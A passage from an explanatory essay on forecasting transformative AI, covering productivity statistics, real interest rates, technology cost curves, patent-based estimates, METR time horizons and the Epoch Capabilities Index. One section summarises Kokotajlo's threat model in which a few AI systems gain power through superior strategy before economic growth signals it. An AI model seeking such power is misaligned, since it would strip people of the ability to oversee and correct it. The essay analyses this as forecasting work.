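| 2 points | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 3 points | 1 year | 2 years | 3½ years |

In the central case, a gain of half a percentage point in annual productivity growth takes about 70 years to detect, and by then output is about 40 percent higher than it would have been without the gain. A gain of one point, which would double the productivity growth that Nordhaus recorded for 2000–14, takes 18 years to detect, and a gain of three points takes two years. Productivity statistics are therefore quite good for ruling out an explosion in growth that has been going on for a few years, but almost useless for ruling out a change on the scale of earlier technologies.

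Real tests do worse than this, because nobody knows the old average exactly. A forecaster who has to estimate it from the 23 years from 1997 through 2019 needs about 76 years to detect a gain of one point, instead of 18. A gain of half a point can never be detected with the same reliability, because waiting longer doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the old average. The three-point gain still takes just over two years. Booms and slumps that last several years lengthen all of these times.

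Looking at smaller groups can help if the effect is concentrated in them. The lab also tracks employment at 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and April 2026, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by 1.1 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment shrank by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0 percent in the least exposed. These workers were only 7.4 percent of the sample, so a gap of nearly six points among them changes the total by less than half a point.

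Looking in more places produces more false alarms. A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate will, on average, find a spurious effect in one of every twenty groups that have none. Researchers also disagree about what caused the decline in junior hiring. The lab cites one study that attributes it to exposure to remote work, and another that found the same age pattern in Denmark but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. The lab's own researchers say the pattern remains when they control for remote work and interest rates.

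### Interest rates as a forecast

Output and employment statistics describe what has already happened, but bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term real interest rates to forecast AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for afterwards, so expecting either fast growth or catastrophe should raise rates.

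The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, including the risk that they won't live to see it. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ (sigma), measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is one, growth of 1 percent a year implies a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 2 percent would raise ρ, and therefore the real rate, by about two percentage points.

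Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates follow expected growth by using inflation-linked bonds, which spared them from having to estimate investors' inflation expectations. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so the points on their charts are not independent and provide less evidence than the same number of separate periods would. They found a similar relationship between rates and professional growth forecasts across a larger set of countries. Both results come from ordinary differences in growth, at rates far below 30 percent.

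In an earlier post on the idea, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have since risen. On 23 July 2026, a ten-year inflation-protected US Treasury bond sold at auction at a real yield of 2.438 percent, the highest for that term since October 2008 (Enna 2026, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*). A thirty-year bond reached 2.973 percent on 20 August, which Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) calls the highest in nearly 25 years. But the same article attributes most of the year's rise to an inflation shock, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* links the big jumps to American tariffs and the start of the US–Iran war. Slower forces can move rates even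 further. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel 2025) attributes a fall of about five points in the underlying real rate of advanced economies to changes in the supply of and demand for capital.

Yields of 2 to 3 percent show that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, but investors may still think it fairly possible. An example with invented probabilities uses the values of ρ and σ above and assumes that growth will be 1 percent a year for 20 years and may then jump to 30 percent for ten. If investors were certain of the jump, the thirty-year real rate would be more than 10 percent. If they thought it had a 50 percent chance, the rate would be about 4.1 percent. At 10 percent it would be about 2.3 percent, only a third of a percentage point higher than with no chance of a jump. The bond is worth most to its owner if growth stays slow, so that possibility dominates the price. A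 10 percent chance of extinction within the 30 years would also add about a third of a point to the rate. Wars and inflation scares can easily move yields by that much.

Good news about AI also may not raise interest rates. If people become less certain about their future income, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. If they care mainly about how they compare with others, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, adds that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. People who expect a dollar to buy much better goods in twenty years might save more now to spend then. Chow and colleagues accept these as exceptions to the effect of growth on rates, but most of these exceptions do not weaken the effect of expected extinction.

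Economic models differ even on whether interest rates would rise or fall. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that households competing for wealth before AI arrives could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. In a later model by Maresca, AI news lowers the safe rate because the gains go to owners of risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds expect to be poorer. In Nordhaus's 2017 draft, real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, whereas the Stanford tracker counts a rise as evidence of transformation.

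The most direct evidence also goes against the simple rule. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major AI models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Taken literally, the simple model would imply that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points.

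Andrews and Farboodi find those numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations. Besides the shift in wealth that Maresca describes, AI profits may go to rich households that save much of what they gain, or faster growth may make government debt safer. The price of insurance against an American default did not move as it would be expected to if the debt had become safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which of the remaining explanations is right, but they conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. The sample is also small, and the correlation between changes in yields and changes in the Metaculus forecast is clear over 15 trading days on either side of a release but not over 30.

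A real interest rate of 10 or 20 percent without high default risk would still be hard to explain by ordinary causes. At present levels, though, a forecaster can't safely take a modest rise as a sign that AI is coming, or a modest fall as a sign that it isn't.

### Adoption lags and the productivity J-curve

A working technology can leave productivity flat for years if few people use it, or if they use it for little. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the share of people who say they use AI has generally risen, although some recent surveys show a fall in use at work. Firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia expect their use of every kind of AI except text generation to grow over the next three years. The gap between present and expected use is especially wide for robots and autonomous vehicles, which do physical work that text generators can't.

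Adopting a new general-purpose technology can also lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Firms have to retrain staff, redesign their work and often write new software. Much of this is investment, because its benefits last for years, but national accounts record a good part of it only as a cost. Suppose a firm of 100 workers makes 100 units a day and moves five of them to reorganising production. Output falls to 95 units with the same workforce, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent, although the five are building something valuable. If the reorganisation later lets all 100 workers make 115 units a day, measured productivity rises by 21 percent from its low point. The true improvement is 15 percent, and the work behind it began when measured productivity was falling.

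American factories fit this description between 1889 and 1919, when productivity growth slowed as electric motors spread. But a J-curve can be used to explain almost any disappointing figure, so it helps to calculate how much investment the accounts would have to miss. Unrecorded investment would have to reach about 2.5 percent of output to hide a half-point rise in true output growth for five years, and about 14 percent to hide a three-point rise for the same period. A J-curve could therefore plausibly hide a modest acceleration, but it is unlikely to hide an explosion in growth that has gone on for several years. This calculation doesn't rule out an explosion that hasn't started yet.

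### Whether the decisive events could come first

These delays matter most if something irreversible could happen during them. Kokotajlo argues against using output to define timelines because a warning is useful only while people can still act on it. The important date is therefore the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Those who define take-off by growth can agree with this and still prefer to measure growth, because anyone can look up GWP, while people may disagree about when the point of no return was even after it has passed. Kokotajlo admits that this alternative is imprecise, but would rather try to make it more precise than rely on GWP, which he considers the wrong thing to measure.

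His next premise is that faster growth would result from better AI and follow it after some delay. He doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, could noticeably speed up the world economy within the next twenty years or so. Few of his critics need to dispute this, and adoption lags and the J-curve both support it.

Kokotajlo then argues that a loss of control would also result from better AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after a shorter delay. A few systems might be able to take power just by being very good at strategy and at predicting people, whereas raising world output requires machines to do a great deal of work cheaply in many places. In one of his scenarios, a human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. Hardly any employer would use it, but it might still outmanoeuvre its opponents. Kokotajlo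 therefore concludes that growth could accelerate years before or after the point of no return, and he thinks after is more likely.

Christiano, who defines a slow transition in terms of output, still expects growth to accelerate first. In Kokotajlo's account of the reply, AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so developers could put each generation to work within months or a few years and speed up the economy before substantially better systems exist. Suppose dangerous systems are five years behind useful ones. Faster growth would come early enough to serve as a warning if the useful systems took two years to spread, but not if they took ten. The disagreement is largely about how long one generation of AI takes to adopt compared with how long a much stronger one takes to build. Estimating the second interval requires measurements of the technology,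 because economic statistics don't measure it.

Kokotajlo also gives a historical precedent, but warns against relying on it heavily. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled much of the Americas, and it was already fairly clear whose institutions would spread, but world growth did not rise much until the 19th century. Roodman's series weakens the example slightly, because it shows some acceleration during the conquests. World output grew by about 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, compared with 0.08 percent over the previous fifteen centuries. But that rise would have been no use as a warning, because if output had varied from year to year by the 1.5 points assumed above, a statistician would have needed more than 350 years of data to detect it.

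## Extrapolating measured cost and performance

Forecasters can also extrapolate measurements of the technology itself. They have tested this approach far more thoroughly than extrapolation from economic statistics, because dozens of technologies have yearly cost records that run for about a decade or longer, while the world economy has only one history. Researchers can test the approach on each record by hindcasting, which means forecasting the later years from the earlier ones and checking the result, as Roodman did with world output.

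### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by the same percentage each year:

cost after t years = present cost × e^(−μt)

Here μ (mu) is the yearly decline in the natural logarithm of cost. When μ is small, it is close to the ordinary percentage decline, but the gap widens as μ grows. A μ of 0.10 means that costs fall by 9.5 percent a year, while a μ of 0.50 means that they fall by 39 percent.

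Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. It relates cost to experience, measured as the total number of units ever made:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−*w*). The percentage saved per doubling, called the learning rate, is 20 percent when *w* is 0.32. Early studies suggested that 20 percent was typical, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) think those studies drew on an unrepresentative sample. They find a learning rate of 23 percent for solar panels in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

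The two laws have different implications for policy. If costs fall with time, a government that wants cheap solar panels can simply wait. If they fall with production, the government can make panels cheaper by buying more.

The data rarely show which law is right. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based only on annual production did worse over short periods, and one that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

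Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws would be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, Wright's law implies that costs also fall at a steady rate, μ = w × r. In the solar data of Lafond and colleagues, *w* is 0.380 and *r* is 0.318, so Wright's law implies a μ of 0.121, the same as the measured value.

Cumulative production usually grows steadily because it is a running total. Suppose that annual production grows by an average of 10 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Under an approximation derived by Lafond and colleagues, the growth of cumulative production then has a standard deviation of only about 2 points. With so little variation, a statistician can't tell whether costs depend on cumulative production or on time. When Lafond and colleagues tested forecasts for 51 products, they used the true future production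 figures in Wright's law, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Its forecasts were still only slightly better than those from Moore's law.

A close correlation between production and cost would not prove that production lowers cost, since people also buy more when prices fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation is well established but the causal link is not.

For a forecast that assumes business as usual, Moore's law is almost as accurate as Wright's law and simpler, because Wright's law also needs a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, for example, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year. Production forecasts have their own errors. Forecasters often assume that adoption follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels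 off, but *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating one.

### A forecast with a margin of error

A central forecast is of limited use without some idea of how wrong it could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the likely error and checked it against history. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

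log cost this year = log cost last year − μ + shock

The drift is the average yearly fall, μ. The shocks are random, with a standard deviation *K* that measures the technology's volatility. In a random walk, each shock has a lasting effect. If a shortage makes panels 20 percent more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20 percent. A fixed trend line would instead imply that the price soon returns to trend.

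To make a forecast, one takes the last *m* yearly changes in log cost. Their average is the estimate of drift, and their standard deviation is the estimate of *K*. The central forecast starts at the latest cost and falls by the estimated drift each year. Its error has a variance of roughly

K² × (t + t²/m)

where *t* is the number of years ahead.

The first term, K² × *t*, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so *t* years add *t* times that variance. This term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

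The second term, K² × t²/m, comes from uncertainty about the drift, which is estimated as the average of *m* changes and so has a variance of K²/m. The error in this estimate is added again every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and its variance is t² times as large. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. In longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty is about the trend.

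For an illustrative technology with K = 0.15 and 20 past changes, a forecast ten years ahead has a variance of 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34, and a standard deviation of 0.58. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 1.14 on the logarithmic scale. Since e^1.14 is about 3.1, the true cost should be within about a factor of three of the central forecast. If costs have been falling at a rate of 0.10, the central forecast is 37 percent of today's cost and the range runs from 12 to 115 percent, so a forecaster could be fairly confident of a large fall but could not quite exclude a small rise.

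### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond collected records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant, including many chemicals as well as transistors, solar panels and beer. They estimated drift and volatility from five yearly changes at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks not being independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, partly because many of the records are yearly averages. They added a single parameter for this carry-over, the same for all technologies, and found that setting it to 0.63 matched the errors well.

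The match is less impressive than it looks, because they chose 0.63 to produce it. Still, one number could easily have failed to fit 20 different forecast lengths at once, and the errors were also distributed roughly as the model predicts. The average of the values estimated separately for each technology was only about 0.25, which the test rejects. The parameter may therefore be making up for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time.

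The correction matters in practice. The table gives the 95 percent range, as a factor above or below the central forecast, for the same illustrative volatility of 0.15.

| Years ahead | 10 past changes | 20 past changes | 20 past changes, with carry-over of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 12.4 |

These ranges treat *K* as known. When the forecaster estimates *K* from the same data, the expected squared error, relative to the estimated *K*², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.12 for 20 changes but 2 for five, so the range is much less reliable when the record is short, as it is for most measures of AI.

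Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the estimation period from 4 changes to 16, roughly as they would if each technology's drift were constant. Trends sometimes break, but too rarely in these records to make old data misleading. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies are more volatile. Transistor costs fell by about 39 percent a year with a volatility *K* of 0.24, while the cost of Japanese beer fell by about 3 percent a year with a *K* of 0.05.

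They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, because the full data showed no significant improvement. Someone forecasting in 1970 could not have known which ones to leave out, so the forecasting record looks better than that person's would have been. The results apply to technologies that are already improving, and are weaker evidence about whether a new one will improve at all.

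Under the model, the price of solar panels had only about a 5 percent chance of being at or above its 2013 level in 2030. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) forecast the costs of six energy technologies from various past years and compared the results with actual costs in 2019. Forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws did better than experts' estimates, with ranges that were more likely to include the true cost and central values that were closer to it. According to Farmer and Lafond, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

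But every method that Meng and colleagues tested underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Farmer and Lafond had found that forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly. Meng and colleagues think that policy, along with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies amount to fewer than six independent tests, because the same changes affected several of them. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the researchers making the same point about correlated technologies and noting that they studied only one period.

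Despite that bias, simple extrapolation seems to have been more accurate than many elaborate models. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models of energy and the economy had overestimated the cost of renewable technologies and underestimated how fast people would install them.

### Estimating improvement from patents

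Many technologies have no usable performance record, but nearly all have patents. Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several colleagues have used patents to estimate how fast technologies improve. Their work shows how well an indirect indicator like patents can replace direct measurement.

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found a correlation of 0.76 between technologies' improvement rates and a measure of how important and immediate their patents were. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, looked for a more reliable predictor using 30 technologies with measured performance, ranging from milling machines and hybrid corn to genome sequencing.

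Triulzi and Magee (2020) describe the procedure in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. They plotted the logarithm of each technology's record-breaking performance against time and took the slope as its measured rate of improvement. Then they mapped the citations among more than five million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015. A patent is central in this network if many chains of citations linking older inventions to newer ones pass through it. Because citation habits change over time, Triulzi and Magee compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomised versions of the network and ranked it among patents of the same year.

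Triulzi and colleagues compared predictors by fitting an equation to a random half of the technologies and using it to predict the improvement rates of the other half. They repeated this many times, with patent data ending in different years. The best predictor was the average centrality of the older patents that a technology's patents cite. They report that centrality accounts for 64 percent of the variance in improvement rates, a correlation of 0.8.

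That is a strong result for a method that uses no data on the technology's own performance. The method is still much less accurate than measuring performance, as a few of the 30 technologies show. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

| Technology | Measured rate | Rate estimated from patents | Ten-year improvement, measured rate | Ten-year improvement, estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
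| Semiconductor memory | 0.432 | 0.454 | 75-fold | 94-fold |
| Wireless transmission | 0.504 | 0.425 | 154-fold | 70-fold |
| Solar power | 0.095 | 0.161 | 2.6-fold | 5-fold |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 | 19-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 | 27-fold | about 27,000-fold |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |

For 21 of the 30 technologies, the estimated rate is within a factor of two of the measured one. This overstates the final equation's accuracy, because it was fitted to the same 30 technologies. A factor of two is also a large error in a growth rate, since doubling the rate squares the total improvement. A direct record of cost or performance usually gives a better estimate. Farmer and Lafond found a volatility of 0.15 for solar panels, so 20 yearly changes would give the drift with a standard error of about 0.034, compared with an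 error of 0.066 in the patent estimate for solar power.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) then applied the method to 1,757 technologies, which together cover the whole American patent system. The predicted rates run from about 2 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to more than 200 percent, for managing networks of client and server computers. According to ITIF (2020), an American technology policy institute, more than 60 percent of the technologies have a predicted rate below 12.5 percent a year. The highest predictions deserve little trust because nobody has checked the equation at such high rates. The fastest of the 30 measured technologies, optical telecommunications, improved by about 92 percent a year.

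A forecaster could reasonably use these estimates to decide which of several hundred obscure fields to investigate first. Most technologies improve slowly, and an unusually central one stands out. Once a field looks important, though, spending a few years measuring its performance directly would be more useful than analyzing its patents in finer detail.

### When extrapolation fails

A correct forecast of a measurement can still mislead if the measurement stops reflecting what people care about. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, the price per watt of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. But buyers of solar electricity also pay for installation and other equipment, whose costs have fallen more slowly, and storage matters more as solar power supplies a larger share of the grid's electricity. The price per television, by contrast, understates progress because televisions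 have improved greatly. Customers can also start to care about something else, as some buyers of disk drives did.

Physical limits cause a different problem, which a good fit to past data can hide. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend for 150 years. Suppose that fuel costs stay constant while the other 60 percent falls by an illustrative 5 percent a year. Total cost would at first fall by 3 percent a year, and a forecaster who extrapolated that rate would predict a total below the cost of the fuel alone after about 31 years. A more efficient plant would burn less coal, but typical plants already turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, so even doubling that to two-thirds would only halve the fuel bill.

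Farmer and Lafond's error range does not include such a floor, so the forecaster has to look for one in the technology's design. But a limit on one design does not necessarily stop the overall trend. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as a series of overlapping S-curves, in which new designs take over as old ones level off. A forecaster who extends such a trend assumes that another new design will arrive in time.

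A new technology has no trend to extend, so forecasters often borrow a learning rate from a technology that seems similar. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much the forecast then depends on the assumptions, using the example of electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen with electricity. With an assumed learning rate of 20 percent, four doublings of production reduce the cost to 41 percent of its starting value. With a rate of 15 percent the cost falls to 52 percent of that value, and with 25 percent it falls to 32 percent.

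The forecaster must also decide which production counts as experience that lowers a technology's cost. The two main commercial types of electrolyser use different materials and supply chains. If manufacturers build only one type, a model with shared learning predicts that the other will get cheaper too, while a model with separate learning predicts no change in its cost. Most of a project's cost is in supporting equipment, engineering and construction rather than the core device, and experience with these in one country may do little to lower costs in another. Atouife and Jenkins recommend running several models, because more than one is defensible.

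Borrowed learning rates can also be too optimistic. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) calculates the learning rates implied by published projections of how much fusion power plant costs will fall between the first plant of a kind and the tenth. The rates average 19.5 percent for designs that confine the fuel with magnets and 30 percent for those that compress it, usually with lasers. Going from one plant to ten is only 3.3 doublings, but at these rates it would cut costs by 51 and 69 percent respectively. The paper judges these rates infeasible given the history of fission plants. Atouife and Jenkins note that nuclear reactors worldwide have sometimes become more expensive with experience, although South Korea appears to have reduced its costs.

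Experts may be more useful here if they describe the technology instead of guessing its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. Researchers then look up the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. In a check against onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. That is encouraging, but all three are energy technologies that were later built in large numbers.

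Finally, a forecast may be right about a technology that no longer matters because another has overtaken it. In Farmer and Lafond's example, solar panels start at three times the cost of a rival whose cost stays constant, and with a drift of 0.10 they become cheaper after about 11 years. This could not be predicted from the rival's past costs alone.

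## Measuring and extrapolating AI capability

AI has no natural unit of performance like the watt or the transistor. Tests of AI models, known as benchmarks, mostly record the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. These scores are poor for extrapolating trends because they cannot rise above 100 percent, ten points on one benchmark may be much harder to gain than ten on another, and new models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Forecasters need a scale that covers both weak and strong models, so researchers have had to construct one.

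### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to define a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

The study began with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a financial testing program run thirty times faster takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

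METR then recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. The researchers themselves estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human attempt.

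Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the decline, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and β (beta) are numbers chosen to match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half whatever β is, so *h* is the time horizon. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. For an illustrative model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, the chance of success is 88 percent on six-minute tasks, 36 percent on two-hour tasks and 12 percent on ten-hour tasks. It is 80 percent on 12-minute tasks, which are a fifth of the horizon. Similarly, the 80 percent horizons of real models are between a sixth and a quarter of their 50 percent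 horizons.

The AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is the time people needed to do the tasks. The model may have taken much less time, and its horizon could be quite different in another kind of work.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240 days.

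They trust this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together, which shifts the line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times likewise changed by less than 10 percent, though individual horizons proved much less certain.

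### From seven months to about four

METR revised its estimates in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The table compares doubling times on the two sets of tasks. The last column is calculated from the revised rate.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year, revised |
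|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

One reason the first row barely changes is that METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, estimated growth is faster because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4, by 35 and 57 percent, and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent. Those models had not changed, so this part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But growth also looks faster on either set of tasks when the trend line starts later, which a change of tasks can't explain.

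Doublings of the time horizon can represent unequal advances in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. By METR's revised figures, models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of 60. This may account for some of the rapid growth in those years, but it does not account for growth since then.

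The competing rates were first tested in 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, while Cotra's median was 24, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Within weeks this forecast looked too low, as Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 percent range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were still hard enough to challenge the model.

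On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

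The revised estimate for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 is 320 minutes. A year of growth from there would give 19 hours at the rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023, and 93 hours at the rate since 2024. Of these, 37 hours is closest to the 40-hour week reported in the press. This is only one comparison, the press figure is rounded, and the set of tasks has changed, but the result counts against the seven-month doubling time as a description of 2026.

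The week-long horizon is also specific to work that a computer can check. METR's update included more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines existing benchmarks instead of writing new tasks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts 37 of them on a single scale, by the count in Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the standard form, each model has an ability θ (theta), and each test has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak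 ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the recorded results at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 12 percent on the hard one. A model with an ability of 150 scores 98 percent and 50 percent. The gain is 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one, but under the formula both gains result from the same ten-point rise in ability. Researchers can also use the formula to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

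The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the best score rose from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. Each score is uncertain by two or three points either way, which is around two months of progress at that pace.

ECI covers many more subjects than METR's tasks, but its points have no meaning outside the index. A forecaster can estimate when a model will reach a score of 175 without knowing what such a model could do. A time horizon of a month gives at least a rough idea of the work a model could do.

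### Pretraining loss

Developers can also measure a model before it has learned to carry out tasks. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text and computer code. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach the model to reason and solve problems.

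Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". That word's contribution to the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 2.30 for 10 percent. The loss is the average of these values over every token in the sample. A lower loss is better, but it has a floor above zero because nobody could predict every word that people write.

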